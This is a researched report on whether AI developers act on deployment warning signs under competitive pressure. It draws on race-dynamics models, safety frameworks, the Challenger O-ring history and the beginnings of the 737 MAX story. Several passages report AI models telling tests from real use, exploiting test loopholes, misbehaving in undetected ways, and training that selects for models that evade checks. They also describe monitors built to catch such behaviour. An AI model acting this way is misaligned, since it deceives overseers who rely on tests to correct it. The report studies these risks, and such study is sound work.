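# Do AI developers and governments act on what deployment teaches them when they are competing?

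## What counts as acting on a lesson

Iterative alignment is an approach to AI safety in which developers release AI systems in steps, watch how each one fails and correct the failures before the next step. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims, or takes actions that nobody authorised. The approach matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because nobody has run anything like them before.

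OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prefers the name "iterative deployment" and explains why in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive in a single jump. It therefore treated its existing systems as practice, with more caution than their power warranted. In 2019, it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes an ideal form of the practice, in which the developer increases a model's exposure to the outside world only as evidence of its safety accumulates, and can adjust or end the deployment at any time.

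The plan responds to an older premise, discussed in *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, that people must get alignment right the first time a system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure would kill everyone. The reply is that AI has progressed in increments, so developers get many tries. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He adds that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not yet superhuman.

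Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes the loop in detail. The developer trains a base model to be helpful and honest, and audits it along the way with several independent methods. If an audit turns up a sign of misalignment, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again, repeating this until the signs stop. If the same failure keeps coming back, the developer changes its plan. The developer releases the model only after the signs have stopped, then monitors it and may go back to looking for a cause if a problem appears.

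All of this assumes that somebody will act on the problems they see. According to *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, trial and error works in most technical fields so long as people can see the problems and iterate on them. Seeing problems is a technical matter, but iterating also requires somebody willing to do something different next time and accept a disadvantage while competitors carry on. *Putting up Bumpers* includes the same condition. If alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, its plan works only where competition and regulation leave developers as much time as they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

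Failing to act on what is already known may be a bigger problem than not knowing enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

### Four steps from a warning to a lasting change

A warning sign is an incident, test result or internal study that shows a problem before its worst consequence occurs. It makes people safer only if someone notices it, someone with authority hears of it, the organisation acts on it, and the change lasts. This report uses these steps to identify where a response broke down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a similar sequence, borrowed from cybersecurity, as a procedure for AI developers to adopt (preparation, monitoring, execution,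 follow-up).

Problems can be hard to notice both before and after a model's release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. Once a model is in use, O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to have more data than they can process and alarms that go off too often or too seldom.

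A developer can notice a warning and still not act on it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance which triggers call for a response and who has the authority to order it. Without such rules, engineers may discuss a concern for weeks without it ever reaching anyone who can change a launch date.

The company must then decide how to respond. Restricting or withdrawing a model can lose it money, damage its reputation and expose it to legal claims, and race pressure (the expected loss of customers, investment or strategic position from moving more slowly than rivals) may make it more likely to choose a quick fix. One way to avoid this problem is to automate part of the decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that act on their own, describes staged rollouts in which an update has to meet preset criteria under real traffic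 and is automatically rolled back if it does not.

Whether a change lasts depends on routine testing. The same survey recommends adding each failure to a permanent collection of tests and running them all before every update, so that developers notice if an old fault returns. This slows iteration, so a developer in a hurry will want to skip it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the company's own account of the four steps going well. During a limited, monitored internal trial, a new model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the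 new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

### Five responses and what they cost

Acting on a lesson can mean anything from an afternoon's work to a reorganisation. The table ranks five responses from least to most demanding and compares them with what a restaurant might do after guests fall ill.

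| Response | What the developer does | What the restaurant does |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Fixes the observed fault and leaves the schedule and the way of building unchanged | Throws out the bad mayonnaise and keeps serving |
| Rollback | Withdraws a released version and restores an earlier one | Takes the new dish off the menu and brings back the old one |
| Delay | Moves a planned release or training run to a later date because of a safety concern | Opens its second branch a month late, after checking the fridges |
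| Pause | Stops work already under way until a condition is met | Shuts the kitchen until an inspector has passed it |
| Changed method | Lastingly changes how it trains, tests or approves systems, beyond the fault that prompted the change | Buys, stores and checks all its food differently from then on |

The order is approximate, since a two-day pause may burden a developer less than a month's delay, and a difficult patch may burden it more than going back to last week's version. Developers can also combine responses. OpenAI's account describes a pause followed by new tests and monitoring, which will amount to a changed method if the company keeps using them for later models.

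O'Brien and colleagues offer a finer scale of responses for models already in use. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Every response except shutdown leaves the model in service and would usually count as a patch. All of them require the developer to control access to the model, which it can't do with open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters.

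The scale ranks responses by how much a developer gives up, and a response that gives up little can be the right one. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for outcomes, and finds that one badly written exercise has been rewarding it for cheating. *Putting up Bumpers* notes that redesigning the reward or removing a batch of poorly labelled data may be enough in such easy cases. The fix is adequate if it treats the cause rather than only masking the first symptoms. Delaying a launch for months over a fault with a small, known cause would gain nothing and would keep other improvements from users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* accordingly proposes strict release checks for systems with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

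Patches become worrying when they accumulate. Each time a developer catches a warning sign, adjusts the training and tries again, it selects slightly for models that evade its tests, and the model that finally passes may be one of them. Anthropic estimates that a developer with a wide range of excellent checks could plausibly repeat this thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks might run into trouble after a handful of attempts. Patching many unrelated faults looks like ordinary maintenance, but repeatedly patching the same fault suggests that the development process is causing it. Patching is then no longer an adequate response, even if each patch worked.

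### Promises made in advance

Some developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which precautions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

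Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules require stronger precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the two thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, such as by helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen. Safeguards are then required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

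In the table's terms, a commitment to halt deployment is a promise to delay, and a commitment to halt development is a promise to pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, of which nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve also provide for revision, which is sensible while knowledge of the risks is growing but lets a developer rewrite a commitment when it starts to constrain them. The comparison dates from December 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

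A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early example, in which the company described its evaluations, its training of the model to refuse certain requests and its monitoring for misuse, and acknowledged that these had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. System cards are often the only public record of what a developer knew when it decided to launch.

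### Six questions, and the trouble with the answers

Six questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a rocket launch, a chatbot update and a law:

- What did people see?
- Who saw it: users, employees, outside testers?
- How long did it take from then until somebody acted?
- What did the action cost in money, customers or lead, meaning the distance to the next developer?
- Did the fault recur?
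- What did rivals do?

A long gap between noticing a problem and acting on it suggests that the warning was slow to reach decision-makers, or that they heard it and chose to wait. Checking whether the problem recurs shows whether the change lasted. Rivals' behavior is direct evidence about race pressure, since a developer that accepted a two-month delay and lost no customers had less to fear from competition than it may have thought.

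OpenAI's account of its long-running model only partly answers these questions. It gives specifics about what the model did and the new safeguards, but not the pause's start date, length or cost. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. That is encouraging, but several weeks is a short time in which to judge recurrence.

Most of the evidence on AI developers is of this kind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare it to companies "checking their own homework". They note that an outsider working from public information often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Access to inside information only partly helps, because developers can influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight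 Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same incentive to disclose selectively, and suggests third-party audits and independent benchmarks to make selective disclosure harder to sustain.

Near misses are especially likely to be missing from the public record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally for AI research, with little outside oversight. If staff catch a failure there, it may never become public. The missing cases probably make developers' records look better than they are, because developers have more reason to publish the failures they handled well. Good conduct can also go unseen, as when a company postpones a launch whose date it never announced.

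Motives are even harder to judge. A company may delay a launch because the model is unsafe, because it is not good enough yet, or because computing power is short, and safety is the explanation that makes the company look best. Several reasons can apply at once. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that he thought the effort was legitimate, and also that the company would have lost more researchers without a pause.

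Finally, outsiders can rarely verify a delay because they rarely know the original date. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reported that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Tech Trenches, a newsletter hostile to the company, objected that outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see the training start. Its writer still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company's statement is more credible when a falsehood could bring penalties, so a prospectus is better evidence than an essay by the company's chief executive.

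## Why competition might turn lessons into patches

Competition most discourages the responses that take longest, such as a delay or a changed method. In a petition in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

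A simple mathematical model shows why developers who understood the danger might not slow down, even though a disaster would hurt them too.

### How a leader spends its lead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

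A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can make up the gap only by taking fewer precautions, so to win it must set its own safety below s − Δ. It has two options:

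- If it overtakes, it wins with safety just under s − Δ, so its expected payoff is almost s − Δ.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Choosing a lower level would add risk without any benefit to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but leave out most of the steps.

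For example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can keep without being overtaken is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could overtake it with safety just under 0.5. That would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2. At that point the follower expects 0.1 either way and has no reason to cut further. If the enmity were only 0.1, the same lead would allow complete safety, because the follower would get 0.9 by letting the leader win and could expect no more by overtaking.

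In the model, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead and its rival's enmity. This suggests how a lesson could become a patch, although the teams in the model choose once and learn nothing along the way. Suppose a test shows that the leader's precautions are weaker than it believed. Restoring them would slow the leader down, and its lead has not grown. The leader will look for a repair that barely slows it, such as a patch.

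### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase when teams know more. They compared three situations, which are easiest to follow with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
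| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% |

A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but full information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 60% with five teams that know nothing instead of two.

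These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to succeed takes the whole prize, that precautions always slow a team down and never make its product more attractive, and that teams choose their level of safety once, so none can watch a rival slow down and do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the results also assume a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If a team that comes second still does well, enmity is lower and teams can be more cautious under the same formula.

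### What happens if teams can respond to each other

Economists have since relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that can each see whether the other has stopped. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each company keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. Only the low-risk case fits Axios's description of the AI race as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by continuing regardless. An essay from August 2026 is titled *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

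Information has a different effect here because it concerns what a rival is doing as well as how close it is. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also do harm when the companies only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, shows that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities, since a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

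In these models a lesson can change behaviour. If a warning sign convinces both companies that the danger is higher than they thought, they may move from racing to stopping. Remarks by two executives suggest that they think this way, though neither committed to anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, and replied "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

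Other models predict worse outcomes. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the potential catastrophe does not deter companies if it would hit all of them and the winner gains a large enough advantage. By that reasoning, a smaller disaster would not slow them either, because the winner's advantage would remain. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In their model, dividing the same resources among more companies also shifts spending from safety to speed.

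Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might matter. If three developers race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Requiring each developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance only to 54%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

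Experimental evidence is scarcer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had expected them to. People's general attitude to risk also did not predict their choices.

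In a further, unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm everyone. Still, the experiment gives some evidence that people match a rival's behavior, whether it is cautious or reckless.

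### "Someone else will build it"

Developers have a ready answer to the suggestion that they should simply stop, which is that somebody worse would take their place. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If one developer pauses, its rivals continue.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. The developer that pauses loses influence over the industry and governments.
4. The pause therefore makes the world less safe.

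The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. If this were a sufficient excuse, it would also excuse a hired killer, since there is always someone else willing to do the job. But Glover thinks the argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much, because if everyone took such jobs only when an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken them, the outcome would be the same. He thinks it is more promising to look at the side effects of refusing.

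If one developer paused, its rivals would probably continue, though not necessarily at the same speed. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but by less. He warns that this depends on how the prize is divided. Glover describes spirals in which each person's choice affects the next person's, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. A pause could start a spiral of restraint, particularly if rivals share the worry that prompted it.

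In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people overestimate how hard economic incentives are to resist. Her examples of valuable technologies people have held back include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, which countries barely pursue despite having no explicit agreement about it. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples are good evidence that societies can restrain a technology, but weaker evidence that a lone company would hold back, because much of the restraint came from regulators or a widespread taboo.

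**Are the rivals less careful?** Every developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. If a developer's closest rival is just as careful, being overtaken changes little.

The size of the lead also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader uses its lead to take precautions, such as pausing to make its system safer. A pause from which it learns nothing only shrinks the lead. With an enmity of 0.5, shrinking the lead from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the safety it supports from 0.2 to 0.1. A developer six months ahead could use three of those months for safety work and still finish first, so the premise is most relevant to pauses longer than the lead.

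**Does the pauser lose influence?** Glover thinks refusing a job on principle can change what colleagues consider acceptable, and lets the refuser campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. He concedes that this may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other job prospects. A famous person such as Bertrand Russell would have more effect. A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position, but its fame comes partly from its products, and it could lose some of that fame by falling behind.

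Even if all three premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on how large the effects are. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. He concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share. If more time for safety research reduces the risk gradually, then a few weeks' delay has some value even though rivals continue. If all that matters is whether anybody ever builds the system, one developer's delay achieves nothing while rivals continue.

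Grace lists several good replies available to people who hold the argument, some of them from the writer Scott Alexander. Pressure to slow down may mostly affect the United States and the most safety-minded companies, leaving more reckless countries and companies to shape the future. Safety research may also be most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, in which case a careful developer should stay near the frontier. The argument is often about countries too. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Amodei wants to slow down, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

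*Against racing to AGI* replies that international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits of winning with much less risk. That is a reason for governments to negotiate, but a company still has to decide what to do before those negotiations succeed. The "someone else" argument is convincing against a long, unconditional pause by a developer with a small lead, but much weaker against a delay shorter than the lead or an offer to stop if others do.

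### How competition could improve safety

Amodei believes competition can also push developers toward responsible practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risks help the public oversee the industry.

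He admits that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. He adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so competing to match them does little to make up for a faster race. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

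Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, and he gives no figures for how often rivals copied a practice. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but it should work better for some practices than for others. A recruit can read a published policy and a rival can copy a published technique, but neither is likely to notice a launch quietly postponed for three weeks. Rivals also have more reason to copy practices that require little sacrifice, and delaying a launch means giving up time.

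Developers may also invest in safety because accidents are expensive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on a supplier's language model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost and its competitors benefit. Competition therefore generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. These results are less reassuring about frontier developers, because they are the suppliers and the paper excludes catastrophic risks.

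Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made without consent, which harm the victims but not the developer. Liability works less well if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would have a reason to demand minimum precautions. Amodei also wants regulation in addition to liability.

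Companies may also act because they fear stricter laws. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that this fear and customer demand can make safety profitable, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Companies will also stop fearing stricter laws if a government never carries out its threats.

### What each view predicts

These views lead to different expectations about what happens after a warning sign:

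| | If race pressure dominates | If recruits, customers and liability reward safety |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's response | A patch, unless it has a comfortable lead | A delay or changed method when the fault could damage its reputation or cost it money |
| A close rival | Makes a delay less likely | Gives the developer more reason to compete on safety |
| Rivals' response to a delay | They use the time to catch up | They adopt similar practices |
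| The fault afterwards | Returns, perhaps in another form | Becomes rarer across the industry |

Fudenberg and Koh's work also suggests that if developers are mainly waiting for each other, they would slow down together once they agreed that the danger was high and could see what the others were doing. Private delays would then achieve little, but a public one, such as the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026, might prompt others to follow.

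How a company responds to a fault may also depend on whether customers notice it. Customers notice a chatbot that insults them, so the company has a commercial reason to correct it properly. It has less commercial reason to correct a sign of misalignment that appears only in an internal test, and doing so may take months. The strongest evidence against the race model would be a developer that spent those months correcting a fault no outsider had seen, even with a rival close behind.

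## Ignored warnings in spaceflight and aviation, and an exception in nuclear power

People in an organisation can watch a fault get worse for years without anyone deciding to ignore it. They gradually accept it as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. She developed the concept while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members.

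Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. On Challenger's last flight, a joint in the right booster failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

### How damaged seals became an acceptable risk

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how they came to keep flying the shuttle even though gas had burnt some of the rings.

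| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the metal parts of a joint bent apart and loosened the seal | Thiokol doubted that it mattered. NASA engineers objected, and the programme later fitted larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
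| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened | NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, so flights continued |
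| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), gas got past main rings in both boosters and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April to July 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches. Its backup eroded too | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six launches in a row |

In *Theorizing disaster*, an account of her own research, Vaughan (2004) describes a sequence that repeated from one shuttle launch to the next. Engineers treated damage as a possible sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The successful flight that followed became a precedent for accepting more damage.

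The 1985 result should have ended the sequence, because the erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the joints between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, replied that the pressure in the pre-launch leak test had been too low to reveal a ring that could not seal. NASA had therefore raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints to the level already used on the others.

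That patch probably made the damage more frequent. The leak test forced air through the protective putty in the joint, leaving holes through which jets of hot gas could reach the ring. NASA found damage to the joints between segments on one of nine flights before it raised the test pressure on them in 1984, and on more than half of flights afterwards. On the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went up. NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983, so pressure may not explain the whole increase. But witnesses from both organisations admitted knowing that the test could cause holes in the putty.

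Some engineers wanted a proper repair. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company that a failure could kill people. He also warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't find a solution soon, so competition was a reason to fix the fault. Thiokol set up a task force in August, but in October one of its members wrote a memo that began "HELP!" and complained that colleagues were delaying the work by every possible means.

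In December, NASA staff asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem, although it had no fix for it. When the Commission asked the engineer who wrote the request why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, and it did not come up as an open constraint in the final reviews. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

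### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. In a teleconference with NASA staff that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

NASA's managers questioned whether cold was the problem, since gas had also leaked past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. The participants compared only flights with damage, and the temperatures of those flights showed no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission included flights without damage, it found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

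Those figures are less decisive than they look. They cover only the joints between segments. If we include the nozzle joints, the Commission's flight records show damage on 10 of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the damaged ones is about 1 in 300 when we count only the joints between segments, but about 1 in 11 when we include the nozzle joints. The first count is more relevant because the joint that failed was between segments, but the number of flights was small either way.

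Thiokol had more direct evidence from a laboratory test. By June 1985, it had measured how well a ring stayed in contact with metal surfaces as they moved apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a launch, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Mulloy pointed to two other tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in an actual joint.

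According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch.

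Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening its staff had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. This reversal mattered because they had no data at such low temperatures. Their uncertainty was enough to justify a delay under the usual standard, but not under the new one.

The people responsible for the final decision heard none of this. Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the O-ring question, which he considered settled at his own level. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. It concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known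 all the facts.

### Did managers overrule the engineers?

Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake by people who were following their organisation's normal practices. She had expected to write about misconduct, and began with roughly the simplest account, in which engineers warned about the seals for years and managers ignored them to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind after examining the archive, which held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents.

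Her main evidence is that managers and engineers had agreed about the seals until the night before the launch. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had produced the analyses that justified earlier flights, and Boisjoly himself had considered the risk acceptable. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked the Commission, appeared in the paperwork for every shuttle component because NASA required engineers to assess any remaining risk. The Commission had also heard from an unrepresentative group. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch.

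Vaughan proposes three causes. Repeated decisions created a shared belief that erosion was safe. Tight budgets and schedules led managers and engineers to see safety compromises as normal. And the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, because a day of argument at the lowest level was cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. One manager told her he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences.

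Vaughan's explanation fits the years of gradual acceptance well, but it is less convincing about the night before the launch, when engineers objected and managers reversed their advice. Boisjoly complained to Vaughan that she had made them "sound like puppets". Her claim that nobody broke the rules also conflicts with the Rogers Commission, which found that the project had failed to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which NASA's own procedures required.

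The disagreement affects what should change. If a few reckless managers caused the accident, NASA could replace them, but if Vaughan is right, their successors would face the same pressures and probably make similar choices. NASA did not fly again until September 1988, after an expensive redesign of the joint that fixed the original fault. But by 1996 Vaughan was warning that budget pressure had returned, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after NASA had grown used to another recurring fault, foam that came loose at launch and struck the shuttle.

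NASA could still delay launches. The same booster engineers had once prompted a two-month delay, and NASA had postponed Challenger's last launch three times. It routinely delayed launches for familiar reasons, but a fault that everyone had already accepted no longer seemed a reason to stop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

NASA competed for money from Congress but had no direct competitor, while Boeing had Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, agreed to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing soon dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on its existing 737 instead.

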